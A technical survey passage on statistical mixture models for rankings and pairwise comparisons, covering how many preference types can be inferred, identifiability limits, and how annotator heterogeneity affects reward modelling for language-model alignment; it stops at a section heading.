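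The smallest of the 33 types that Ali and colleagues describe has nine members, all of whom applied for two or three of the available programmes in home economics teaching. Another has 119 members, who mostly wanted an evening arts degree at University College Dublin. Both types are easy to interpret, but a model chosen by BIC would probably not have included them. An infinite Mallows mixture penalizes small types much less. It predicts the first member's list no better than chance, but can then give high probability to similar lists.

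Caron and colleagues also present finding small groups as an advantage of their infinite mixture. However, only one type in their results had between 11 and 1,200 members. It had 47, and Caron and colleagues could only describe it as "mixed". Its members' choices were spread more widely than those of any other type.

The common root of their model probably explains part of this, because it largely determines the worths of small types. If nine applicants form a type and all put the same rare programme first, the programme gets a worth of about 0.1 out of a total of about 5, so its predicted share of the type's first choices is only 2%. Under a Mallows type with a precision of 0.7 at the first place, that share would be 50%. The sampler may also contribute, because the worths it proposes for a new type will rarely fit an unusual list.

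Mallows mixtures also produce small types because they exclude people who almost fit a larger one. With a precision of 0.5, a programme 60 places further down the central ranking is e^(−30) times as likely to be chosen, or about one ten-trillionth as likely. One odd choice can therefore exclude an applicant from a type that suits the rest of their list. A Plackett–Luce type tolerates odd choices better because it can match each programme's worth to how often members list it. Some of the 114 people with a type of their own may be alone only because they listed one unexpected programme.

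A related effect may explain a result that Ali and colleagues count as a success for the infinite mixture. In its 20 largest types, which held 92% of applicants, the precisions for the first five places were all above 0.6 and mostly above 1. When they fitted a finite mixture of 20 generalized Mallows models by EM, most of the precisions were around 0.07. But if only 5% of a type's members chose their first programme at random and the rest followed a precision of 1, the estimate for the whole type would also be about 0.07. The finite mixture had to include all such applicants in its 20 types, while the infinite mixture could place them in additional types. EM may also have stopped at a poor solution.

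The high precisions are hard to believe. With a precision of at least 0.6, at least 45% of a type's members put the same programme first. Across the 20 largest types, that would mean at least 41% of all applicants put one of just 20 programmes first. In the three types whose worths Caron and colleagues print, the most popular programme accounts for only 8%, 11% and 14% of first choices. The two analyses find different types, but those of Ali and colleagues are generally broader, so their members should agree less. A count of first choices would show which model describes the applicants better, but neither paper reports one.

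## What the inferred number of types means

Analyses of the Irish college applications reported anything from about 20 to 177 types, partly because the researchers were not all counting the same thing. A "number of types" can be any of these:

- the population count, which is the number of types among everyone who might have been asked
- the occupied count, which is the number of types with at least one member in the sample, and which can change with every sweep of the sampler
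- the reported count, which is the number of groups in the single grouping that the analyst publishes.

A Dirichlet process mixture assumes that the population contains infinitely many types, and no amount of data can change that assumption. Analysts therefore tend to use the number of types with at least one member in the sample as an estimate of a finite number of types in the population. Geneticists, for example, have estimated the number of distinct populations among 216 impalas this way.

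### Surplus types in a Dirichlet process mixture

If a population has a finite number of types, the posterior probability of that number should approach 1 as the sample grows. Statisticians call this property consistency, and Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed concentration α do not have it. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives the simplest proof. It shows that when an infinite mixture of normal distributions with the correct variance is fitted to data from one normal distribution, the posterior probability of a single occupied type goes to 0 as the data accumulate. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves for many other models that the posterior probability of the true number does not approach 1.

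Miller and Harrison trace the problem mainly to the prior on the sizes of the types, rather than to the fact that the expected number of types under the prior grows with the sample. The prior on sizes penalizes adding a tiny type only slightly. If N rankers occupy two types, the prior probability that these have a and N − a members is proportional to 1/(a(N − a)), whatever the value of α. For 1,000 rankers, the smaller type has a single member with probability 0.13, and ten or fewer with probability 0.39.

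Suppose that all N rankers really belong to one type and that α = 1. The prior probability that they all share a type is 1/N, and the prior probability that exactly one of them is alone while the rest share a type is 1/(N − 1). These are almost equal, so the prior does little to discourage splitting off one ranker, and the data would have to provide the evidence against it.

When all rankers share a type, a new type explains their orders no better, on average, than the true one. Suppose there are three items and the true type is a Mallows type with central ranking A, B, C and precision 1. A new type gives every order an average probability of 1/6. This is about a third of the true type's probability for the central order, but about seven times its probability for the reverse order. The reverse order is correspondingly rare, and this ratio averages exactly 1 over all rankers. In a large sample,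 the posterior odds of one ranker being alone, against everyone sharing a type, therefore approach α.

The same calculation for a surplus type with k members gives odds of α/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the probability of a single type goes to 0, as in the normal example, but it does so very slowly, and α makes a large difference. Counting only surplus types with up to ten members, the long-run probability of a single type is at most 0.25 when α = 1 and at most 0.93 when α = 0.025. A small enough α can therefore make the problem hard to notice at practical sample sizes. Zuccato and colleagues used α = 0.025 in the simulations where their Mallows mixture usually found the right number of types.

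The general theorem covers Dirichlet process mixtures of rankings of a fixed set of items. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), which extends the theorem, separates its conditions into one on the prior over groupings and one on the data and the model of a single type. The paper notes that the Dirichlet process meets the first. Rankings of a fixed set of items meet the second because there are finitely many possible lists and each has a positive probability under a new type.

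The theorem thus applies to the infinite Mallows mixtures of Meilă and Chen and of Zuccato and colleagues, since both fix α. (Miller and Harrison state it for continuous parameters, and a central ranking is not continuous, but their proof does not depend on continuity.) It does not directly apply to WAND or to the Plackett–Luce mixture of Caron and colleagues, since both infer α. The types in the Plackett–Luce mixture also share a common root, whereas the theorem assumes that their preferences are independent draws from a fixed base distribution.

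### Learning the concentration, or ignoring small types

Inferring α might be enough to solve the problem of surplus types. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a sample occupies only a few types, the posterior distribution of α moves towards 0 at a rate of about 1/log N, and the odds of surplus types fall with it. This rate is slow. With one occupied type and an exponential prior on α with mean 1, the posterior mean of α is about 0.12 for a thousand rankers and 0.07 for a million.

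They prove that the probability of the true number then approaches 1, under these conditions:

- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near 0, and it gives little weight to large values.
- All types have distributions of the same shape on a bounded interval, such as uniform distributions, and differ only in location.
- The intervals of different types do not overlap.

With a fixed α, the result fails even under these favourable conditions. The requirement on large values of α can be strict. In one example with uniform distributions, the proof covers gamma priors only if their rate is at least 38, which corresponds to an exponential prior with a mean of at most 0.026.

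No standard ranking model meets the other two conditions. If the intervals do not overlap, a single observation is enough to determine its type. This is not true of rankings from Plackett–Luce types with positive worths or from Mallows types, because every such type can produce every order.

Because of this difference, a prior on α, though sensible, may not make a ranking mixture consistent. With uniform distributions, a large surplus type would usually have produced at least one value outside the true interval, so the odds of a surplus type of size k fall roughly as 1/k², and their sum is finite. With rankings, the odds fall only as 1/k. Their sum over all sizes up to N grows like log N, about as fast as α shrinks, so the two effects might cancel. This comparison is only suggestive, because the α/k formula holds for a fixed k as N grows.

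Another common remedy is to ignore types below some minimum size. Miller and Harrison thought this might produce a consistent estimate, but left the question open. They also object that doing this abandons the model, and that it is unclear what other model would justify it. The analyst has to choose the minimum size, and the count can depend heavily on that choice, as it did for the college applications. A cutoff high enough to remove surplus types may remove real ones too, such as the nine applicants who wanted to teach home economics.

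### A prior on the number of types

Miller and Harrison's preferred remedy is to treat the number of types in the population, K, as finite but unknown. In a mixture of finite mixtures, K has a prior over the positive integers. Given K, the types' shares have a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to γ, and each type's preferences come from the base distribution. The finite mixtures that lead to the Dirichlet process instead set each parameter to α/K, which shrinks as K grows. Here γ can stay fixed, which makes tiny types much less likely.

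For example, if K = 2 and γ = 1, every possible number of rankers in the first type is equally likely. With 1,000 rankers, there are 1,001 possible numbers, and only two of them, 1 and 999, leave exactly one ranker alone. If one type and two types are equally likely a priori, the prior odds of one ranker being alone, against everyone sharing a type, are about 0.002. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, they are about 1. Without the Dirichlet process, the odds keep falling as rankers are added, so the data do not have to outweigh a constant tendency to split. Gnedin's prior, described earlier, takes the same approach.

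Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, apply a mixture of finite mixtures to people who both rate and rank the same items. Each type has a quality q_j for every item j, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and a number θ that measures how closely its members' rankings agree, much like a Mallows precision. Ratings run from 0 (best) to M (worst), and

rating of item j ~ Binomial(M, q_j)
worth of item j = e^(−θ q_j).

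The rankings then follow a Plackett–Luce model with these worths. If two items differ in quality by 0.1, a member ranks the better one higher with probability 0.73 when θ = 10 and 0.98 when θ = 40. The ratings determine the qualities on an absolute scale, so this model avoids the usual problem that only ratios of worths matter.

Pearce and Erosheva give K − 1 a Poisson prior with mean λ, and they infer γ too. Their sampler keeps track of both K and the occupied count, K+. With N rankers, each sweep has four steps:

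1. Reassign each ranker to one of the K current types, with probability proportional to the type's share times the probability of the ranker's ratings and ranking under that type. Then count the occupied types.
2. Redraw the qualities and θ of each occupied type, by proposing small changes and accepting or rejecting them.
3. Redraw K with probability proportional to prior(K) × K!/(K − K+)! × Γ(γK)/Γ(N + γK), and then redraw γ.
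4. Draw new preferences for the empty types from the prior, and redraw all the shares.

Rankers can move into the empty types in the next sweep. Suppose 17 rankers occupy two types, with γ = 1 and λ = 1. The sampler sets K to 2 with probability 0.85, which leaves no empty types, and to 3 with probability 0.13. This method, called the telescoping sampler, avoids the complicated moves between models of different sizes that made earlier samplers for such mixtures slow.

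Pearce and Erosheva analysed data from a panel of 17 reviewers who assessed 25 grant proposals for the American Institute of Biological Sciences in 2021. The reviewers rated the proposals from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1, then listed their top six. With λ = 1, the model strongly favoured two occupied types, one with 16 reviewers and the other with a single reviewer. Pearce and Erosheva suggest that the funder should consider whether that reviewer's opinions deserve separate attention.

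This reviewer may not belong to a different type in any useful sense. Pearce and Erosheva also report that the same reviewer was one of two whose ratings were highly inconsistent with their own rankings. Under the model, ratings and rankings reflect the same underlying qualities, so the second type may reflect unusual or careless answers rather than a distinct view of the proposals.

They also analysed the survey on ten kinds of sushi, for which elbow plots had suggested five or six types. The respondents had also rated some of the sushi on a five-point scale, but about 74% of the possible ratings were missing. The model inferred eight types with high posterior probability. The largest contained 20% of the respondents and favoured sea urchin, while the smallest contained 5% and favoured egg.

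The number eight depends partly on the prior. Pearce and Erosheva set λ = 7, which gives K a prior mean of 8, because they wanted a moderate number of easily interpreted types. The fitted model predicted less variation in the ratings than the survey contained, which they attribute to the strong prior on a relatively small number of types. This prior is reasonable for describing the survey, but it makes the result weak evidence that eight groups of sushi eaters exist.

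### Can rankings identify the number?

Miller (2022), in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, proves that in a mixture of finite mixtures the posterior probability of the true K approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, for almost all values of the shares and preferences. The theorem requires the model of each type to be correct and the mixture to be identifiable for every K, meaning that two mixtures with different types or shares never give the same probabilities to the data.

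Ranking models fail this second requirement. Three items have six possible orders, so a distribution over those orders has five free probabilities. A mixture of three Plackett–Luce types has eight free parameters, so many different mixtures give the same probabilities. More items help, but for any fixed set of items, a large enough K causes the same problem.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) gives more precise limits. With m items, some mixtures of K types cannot be told apart once K reaches (m + 1)/2. But if m is at least 6, such mixtures are negligibly rare as long as K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For complete rankings of ten items, ambiguous mixtures exist from six types upwards but are negligibly rare up to 24 types. Eight types of sushi eater would fall within this range even without the ratings. Since Miller's theorem already allows for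 rare exceptions, a prior that limited K to this range would probably restore consistency.

Partial rankings contain less information than full ones. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that if rankers give only their top ten, ambiguous mixtures exist with six or more types, however many items there are. These ambiguous cases may again be exceptional, so the types found in the Irish applications could still be right. But having 533 programmes to choose from does not by itself make the number of types identifiable.

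### When the model of a single type is wrong

A more serious objection to every approach so far is that real people do not choose exactly as a Plackett–Luce or Mallows model predicts. If the model of a single type is wrong, the mixture can fit the data better by splitting one real type into several. For this reason, Miller advises treating any inferred number of types with "extreme skepticism."

Suppose that a population has only one real type. Everyone is indifferent between driving and taking the bus, and does not care what color the bus is. When asked to rank a car, a red bus and a blue bus, each person tosses one coin to decide whether the car goes first or last, and another to order the buses. Four orders then have probability 1/4 each, and the car is never in the middle. But the best single Plackett–Luce model puts the car in the middle 32% of the time.

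Two Plackett–Luce types, one that strongly prefers the car and one that strongly prefers the buses, fit these rankings almost perfectly. With only 20 rankers, adding the second type raises the log-likelihood by about 8, while BIC requires a gain of only 4.5. An analyst would conclude that the population is divided into drivers and bus users. But if each person gives only one ranking, a population of people who toss a coin to choose between the car and the buses would produce the same data. Asking each person again would distinguish the two populations, because the coin-tossers would often switch between the car and the buses.

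More data is needed to detect smaller errors. Suppose the rankers follow the Mallows model with central ranking A, B, C and precision 1, and the analyst fits Plackett–Luce types. The main discrepancy is among rankers who put B first, 73% of whom put A ahead of C, whereas the best single Plackett–Luce model predicts 86%. Correcting this and the other discrepancies could raise the log-likelihood by at most about 0.016 per ranker, so BIC should reject a second type in samples of fewer than about 600 rankers. With enough rankers it will accept one, because the gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of rankers, N, and the penalty only in proportion to log N. Even more data may justify a third type, although there is only one real type.

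Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general result of this kind for mixtures with a prior on K. They assume that finite mixtures of the chosen family can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired but cannot match it exactly. The family must also be identifiable and satisfy some mild technical conditions. As the data grow, the posterior probability of every finite K then goes to 0, so the inferred number of types grows without limit. If the prior caps K, the posterior typically settles at the cap.

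The effect appears at ordinary sample sizes in experiments that fitted mixtures of normal distributions to between 50 and 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal distributions, the posterior settled on the correct number. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. In a dataset of 3,008 mouse brain cells, the inferred number of cell types matched the accepted number for a sample of 100 cells, but kept rising with larger samples.

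This theorem does not strictly apply to rankings of a fixed set of items. A Plackett–Luce type with very unequal worths puts nearly all its probability on one order, so a mixture of enough types can match any distribution in which every order is possible. The number of types needed is at most the number of orders, which is 6 for three items and about 3.6 million for ten. This limit prevents unlimited growth but offers no protection in practice.

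Dirichlet process mixtures probably have the same problem. Cai and colleagues conjecture that their result also holds for these mixtures, and Ascolani and colleagues expect their own consistency result to fail if the model of a type is even slightly wrong. Some sources of error can be modelled directly. WAND, for example, models the uninformative rankers who would otherwise produce spurious types. An analyst can also refit the mixture to random subsets of increasing size. If the inferred number of types keeps rising, it probably depends on the sample size as well as the population.

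### Results that do not depend on a count

These problems affect prediction much less, because surplus types either have too few members to matter or exist because they improve the fit. Miller and Harrison themselves recommend Dirichlet process mixtures for estimating the overall distribution of the data. For describing groups, the co-clustering matrix is more stable than the number of occupied types, because splitting one ranker off from a type of 1,000 adds a whole type but changes only 0.2% of the pairs. To obtain a single grouping from the matrix, Zuccato and colleagues look for the one with the smallest expected distance from the true grouping. They measure distance by the variation of information, which is the amount of information needed to convert each grouping into the other, and approximate its expectation so that they can calculate it from the matrix alone. To estimate a group's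 preferences, they take the preferences of the type each member belonged to in each draw and pool them. If the members often belonged to different types, the pooled preferences will be widely spread, so the estimate reflects some of the uncertainty about the grouping. But the matrix still depends on the model of a single type, and for the coin-tossers it would show two clear blocks.

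## How many comparisons each annotator must give before types can be found

In the transport example, asking each person again would have distinguished the coin-tossers from people with settled preferences. Paired comparisons raise the same problem.

Suppose two equally common types of annotator compare two responses, A and B. One type prefers A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If each annotator answers once, A wins half of the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, and recruiting more annotators does not help distinguish the two cases. If each annotator answers twice, independently, the two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 under indifference. Among 100 annotators, about 82 would give the same answer twice, instead of 50, a difference of more than six standard deviations.

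The information about types therefore lies in the correlation between one person's answers, which can be to different questions. If the type that favours A also favours response C over response D, annotators who choose A will usually choose C as well. The two answers would be independent if there were only a single Bradley–Terry type. To measure this correlation, the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person.

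### What each extra answer reveals

Let p be an annotator's own probability of choosing A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a result equivalent to this:

P(two different annotators disagree) − P(one annotator's two answers disagree) = 2 × the variance of p across annotators.

In the example, the left side is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, and the variance is 0.16. Single anonymous answers determine only the average of p. If A wins 70% of the time, the variance could be anything from 0, when everyone has p = 0.7, to 0.21, when 70% always choose A and the rest never do.

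The result assumes that an annotator's second answer does not depend on the first. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it would seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Annotators with no preference may also go unnoticed if they are forced to choose and pick at random. Repeating the question cannot distinguish them from annotators who find the choice close, but allowing "no preference" as an answer can.

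Lasting differences between annotators can reflect reliability rather than opinion. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotators share one reward function but differ in how reliably they follow it. Suppose the shared reward function favours A over B, and half of the annotators choose A with probability 0.9 while a careless half choose it with probability 0.5. A then wins 70% of the time, and two answers from the same annotator agree with probability 0.66, compared with 0.58 if every annotator chose A with probability 0.7.

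Two answers per person are also too few to identify the types, because the last three populations below have the same average and the same rate of agreement.

| Population | Chooses A | Two answers agree | Chooses A three times out of three | Chooses A four times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Half with p = 0.9, half with p = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
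| 40% with p = 0.99, 60% with p = 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.391 | 0.385 |
| 32% always A, 32% always B, 36% indifferent | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.365 | 0.343 |

Three answers per person are enough to distinguish the lopsided pair of types from the even pair, but distinguishing the even pair from the three-type population takes four. In general, d answers per person to the same question give d independent frequencies, while K types have 2K − 1 unknowns (one probability per type and K − 1 population shares). Two types therefore need at least three answers per person, and three types need at least five, unless other questions supply the missing information.

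Identifying each annotator's type can take many more answers than describing the types. The next table shows the chance of assigning an annotator to the correct type when the analyst already knows the two types, the types are equally common, and they differ by the same amount on every question.

| Comparisons per annotator | 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.7 against 0.3 | 0.6 against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
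| 3 | 97% | 78% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% | 68% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 92% | 75% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 98% | 85% |

Comparisons on which the types agree contribute nothing to these totals, and the types probably agree about the quality of most responses.

### One comparison from each person

With one comparison per person, a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types gives

P(i beats j) = π a_i/(a_i + a_j) + (1 − π) b_i/(b_i + b_j),

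where a and b are the worths for the two types and π is the share of the first.

The data can sometimes determine the types even without correlations between one person's answers. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* proves that with five or more items, the percentages for all pairs determine two Bradley–Terry types and their shares, except for a negligibly rare set of worths. Four items are too few, because their 6 pairs give only 6 equations for the mixture's 7 unknowns. Five items give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. To show that these 10 equations usually have a single solution, the proof uses algebraic geometry to reduce the question to one numerical example, which a computer algebra system can check.

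The theorem covers only two types, and the number of unknowns limits any extension of it. Ten items form 45 pairs, too few to determine the 49 unknowns of five types.

In such data, the only evidence for types is that the percentages do not fit a single Bradley–Terry model, as in the cycle described earlier. A misfit with any other cause would also look like evidence for types. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the percentages exactly.

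The rare exceptions include an important case, in which two types have exactly opposite preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators have some set of log-worths and 40% have the same log-worths with the signs reversed. If the first type prefers i to j with probability q, the population does so with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a type that prefers item A to item B with probability q, and 40% belong to a type with the opposite preferences, which prefers A with probability 1 − q. The expected share of annotators who choose A is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.2q + 0.4. A population in which 20% belong to the first type and 80% are indifferent gives the same share, 0.2q + 0.8 × 0.5. This holds for every pair of items, so if each annotator gives only one comparison, no number of annotators is enough to distinguish the divided population from the mostly indifferent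 one. Types that are only nearly opposite can be distinguished in principle, but the differences in the percentages may be too small to detect.

Complete rankings are much more informative, because each one contains several linked choices by the same person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* proves that rankings of four items always determine two Plackett–Luce types. It also warns about a well-known analysis in which Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to votes for five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. By the limits given earlier, rankings of five items may not determine four types, so a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

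### Two options or three

Reward models work from the features of a response. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write each annotator's reward as

r(x, y) = β · ψ(x, y),

where ψ lists features of the response, such as relevance and style, and β contains the annotator's weights for them. The aim is to learn how β varies across the population. They argue that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal this, however many annotators there are, but that choices among three can.

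They prove their negative result for the case where each person gives one binary answer. If half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever β is. More generally, single answers reveal at most how much more common each β is than −β. That can be enough to identify a finite number of types if none is indifferent and no two are opposites. But if the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, every comparison splits 50–50 however widely people differ, so single answers cannot identify the distribution.

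Asking annotators to choose among three responses instead of two can distinguish a mix of opposite preferences from indifference. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 0 and −2 for half of the annotators and −2, 0 and 2 for the rest. Each pair still splits 50–50. But if annotators pick their favourite of the three, only 12% pick the second response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

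The positive result is a theorem that Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved for models of consumer choice. One choice per person from three or more options determines the whole distribution of β, under these conditions:

- The distribution of β does not have very heavy tails.
- The features of the options vary continuously, at least within a small region.
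- β is independent of the options that a person sees.

The last condition is doubtful when people write their own prompts, since someone who asks for code may want different things from someone who asks for poems. The second condition also matters because, for a fixed set of items with separate worths, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* proves that choices among two or three items leave some mixtures of two types ambiguous, and that adding choices among four items removes the ambiguity.

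Under the same three conditions, two binary answers per person would also determine the distribution of β. Single answers determine its odd moments, such as the mean, and the agreement between pairs of answers determines its even moments, such as the variance. The abstract by Chidambaram and colleagues is therefore too strong in stating that binary comparisons are insufficient with finite data from each user. Finding the distribution requires linked information about each person, and a choice among three provides some, since the favourite beats both of the others.

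Zuccato and colleagues could usually recover the right number of types from paired comparisons because each of their simulated rankers supplied many of these comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied binary answers from one person determine that person's β, but this requires at least as many answers as there are features. For a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, that would mean at least 4,096 comparisons from each annotator. Mixtures avoid this requirement by pooling the answers of everyone in a type.

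An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues gives only modest support to the case for three options. They simulated annotators with three personalities, and each annotator chose once among phrases from a personality test. Two of the personalities, each assigned to 30% of the annotators, were exact opposites, so binary answers could not separate them. The researchers then fitted an EM version of direct preference optimization, which trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model.

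| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Each figure is the accuracy of the best model for that personality. Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, but it remained far below that of models given the true personalities. Part of the gain may have come simply from each choice providing more information.

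### Grouping annotators by net wins

Several comparisons per person make it possible to group annotators whose answers agree, but this works badly when there are many items. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and two annotators who each answer 30 of them will usually have no pair in common.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) replaces each person's answers with a net-win vector, which records each item's wins minus its losses. Someone who prefers A to B, A to C and C to D has net wins of 2 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. Another person who prefers A to E also has a positive entry for A, so the two resemble each other even though they compared no pair in common. For 100 items, the vector has 100 entries instead of one for each of the 4,950 pairs. Wu and colleagues show that this preserves most of the distance between types while removing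 most of the noise.

Their algorithm has three steps, and it uses separate random samples of the answers for grouping and for estimating preferences:

1. Compute every user's net-win vector.
2. Reduce the table of vectors to its r strongest patterns, where r is the number of types, and group users whose reduced vectors are close.
3. Fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group.

They prove that the net-wins algorithm places all but a small fraction of users correctly, and that a few misplaced users do little harm to the estimated preferences. When there are about as many users as items, each user must supply roughly r² comparisons, times powers of logarithms, where r is the number of types. Doubling the number of types therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons needed from each user. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives a method for estimating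 the types' worths from linked comparisons, but its guarantee needs a total number of comparisons that grows with the cube of the number of items, whereas the total for net wins grows about in proportion to the number of items.

The guarantee describes how the required number of comparisons grows, not how many are needed in practice. For two types, 10,000 users and 10,000 items, it requires about 800,000 comparisons per user and still allows 11% of users to be assigned to the wrong type. It also assumes that the analyst knows r, that all types are the same size, and that each type's log-worths are independent random draws. The last assumption makes the types very different, but real types probably agree about many items. Net wins are also of little use for language-model responses that appear only once, although one could instead sum the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses.

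### Personal rewards and average rewards

Some methods learn a separate reward for each user instead of grouping users into types. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a model in which each user has their own weights on a set of features that the system learns from everyone's choices. Kang's diversity condition requires the users' weights to cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. Under this condition, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded however long it runs, but otherwise the loss keeps growing at least logarithmically.

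The idea is sensible, since a system can't learn about a feature that none of its users cares about, however much data it has. A population with few types also helps less than one with many, because two types supply only two sets of weights. But requiring diversity seems to add little, because Kang's other assumptions appear to imply it already. Kang assumes that every user prefers one response to all others by a fixed margin, under every reward function in a closed and bounded family. If an error in the features changes no current user's rewards, it changes none of their favourite responses either. Diversity would matter more for new users, whose weights might differ from everyone else's.

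Kang's model also needs user identities and a lot of data. The main simulation had 10 users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user.

Even an analyst who wants only the average reward needs linked answers. Suppose response A's reward exceeds B's by 2 for 60% of people and falls short by 4 for the other 40%. A wins 54% of single comparisons, but B has the higher average reward, by 0.4. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how often each person must repeat a comparison to correct such errors. If the person chooses A with probability p, the reward difference is

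log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

With d answers per person, an estimator can match the first d terms of the series on average. For p = 0.9, the sum is 0.8 after one term, 1.2 after two and 2.0 after ten; the true value is 2.2. The remaining error shrinks exponentially, so the number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that matters. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Their result concerns averages, and it lets the analyst rank responses correctly without learning anyone's type.

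### What preference datasets supply

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, is a large source of such comparisons. According to Aiyer and Shao, its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 votes per user. Many users must have voted more than once, so there is enough data to look for correlations across the whole population. But 2.7 votes per user is far too few to assign most users to a type, unless the types differ strongly on nearly every question. For ranking language models, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models would be feasible because the same language models recur across votes. The votes are much sparser for training a reward model on individual responses.

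*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) observes that large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons from each annotator. It proposes recording how long people take to answer, as a measure of the strength of their preferences. Combined with anonymous choices, these times can determine the population's average preferences. If people with strong preferences answer faster, the times could also help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

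### When the types come from the prior

A Dirichlet process mixture returns types even when the data contain no evidence of them. Suppose each annotator compares A and B once, and the model gives each type its own probability p of choosing A. The answers give information only about the average of p across the population. The posterior for everything else, including the number of types and how far apart they are, is the prior adjusted only to agree with that average. Raising the concentration α would therefore produce more types from the same answers.

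The co-clustering matrix can be misleading here too. With α = 1 and a uniform prior on p, the posterior probability that two annotators share a type is 0.57 if they gave the same answer and 0.40 if they gave different answers. With more annotators, the matrix would show two faint blocks, one for those who chose A and one for those who chose B, even if everyone were indifferent.

When several mixtures fit equally well, the one EM returns depends on the starting point. The infinite mixture at least spreads its posterior over the alternatives, so an analyst can see that the types are unstable by examining individual draws or repeating the analysis with another α.

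A more direct check is to shuffle the answers to each question among the annotators who answered it, then fit the model again. Shuffling leaves the vote totals unchanged but destroys the correlations between each annotator's answers. If the same types reappear, they do not reflect consistent preferences of individual annotators. When each annotator has given only one answer, there are no such correlations, so the shuffled data are equivalent to the original.

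## Finite mixtures fitted by expectation-maximization in language-model alignment

Researchers who train language models on preferences have also tried to sort annotators into types. The main methods fix the number of types K in advance, give each type its own network, and usually use EM to infer each annotator's type. Statistically, these are finite mixtures of Bradley–Terry models. Because each type has a network instead of a list of worths, refitting it requires a training run rather than applying a formula.

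### The shared algorithm

Start with K reward models r_1, …, r_K and shares π_1, …, π_K. Let L_jk be the probability that a member of type k would give all of annotator j's answers:

L_jk = the product of σ(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)) over annotator j's comparisons.

The E-step, the first half of each round of EM, computes the probability that annotator j belongs to type k:

q_jk = π_k L_jk / (π_1 L_j1 + … + π_K L_jK).

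The M-step updates the shares in the usual way. It also retrains every reward model on all annotators' comparisons, multiplying annotator j's part of the loss for model k by q_jk.

Suppose there are two types of annotator, with shares 0.7 and 0.3, and one annotator has answered three comparisons. The table shows how much higher each reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, and the resulting probability of that choice.

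| Comparison | Gap under r_1 | Probability | Gap under r_2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.731 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| All three | | 0.122 | | 0.192 |

Comparison 3 has the same probability under both models, so it doesn't affect the assignment. Multiplying each type's likelihood by its share gives 0.7 × 0.122 = 0.086 for type 1 and 0.3 × 0.192 = 0.058 for type 2. The annotator therefore belongs to type 1 with probability 0.60 and to type 2 with probability 0.40. In the M-step, their three answers count with weight 0.60 in training r_1 and 0.40 in training r_2.

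Some methods use hard assignment, which places each annotator entirely in one type. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this and also leaves out the shares, assigning each annotator to the type with the largest L_jk. This rule would put this annotator in type 2, although the full calculation favours type 1. The choice of rule matters less when annotators answer more questions. If the annotator had given thirty answers, repeating this pattern ten times, the probability of type 2 would be 0.97 even with the shares included.

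### Serving the worst-off type

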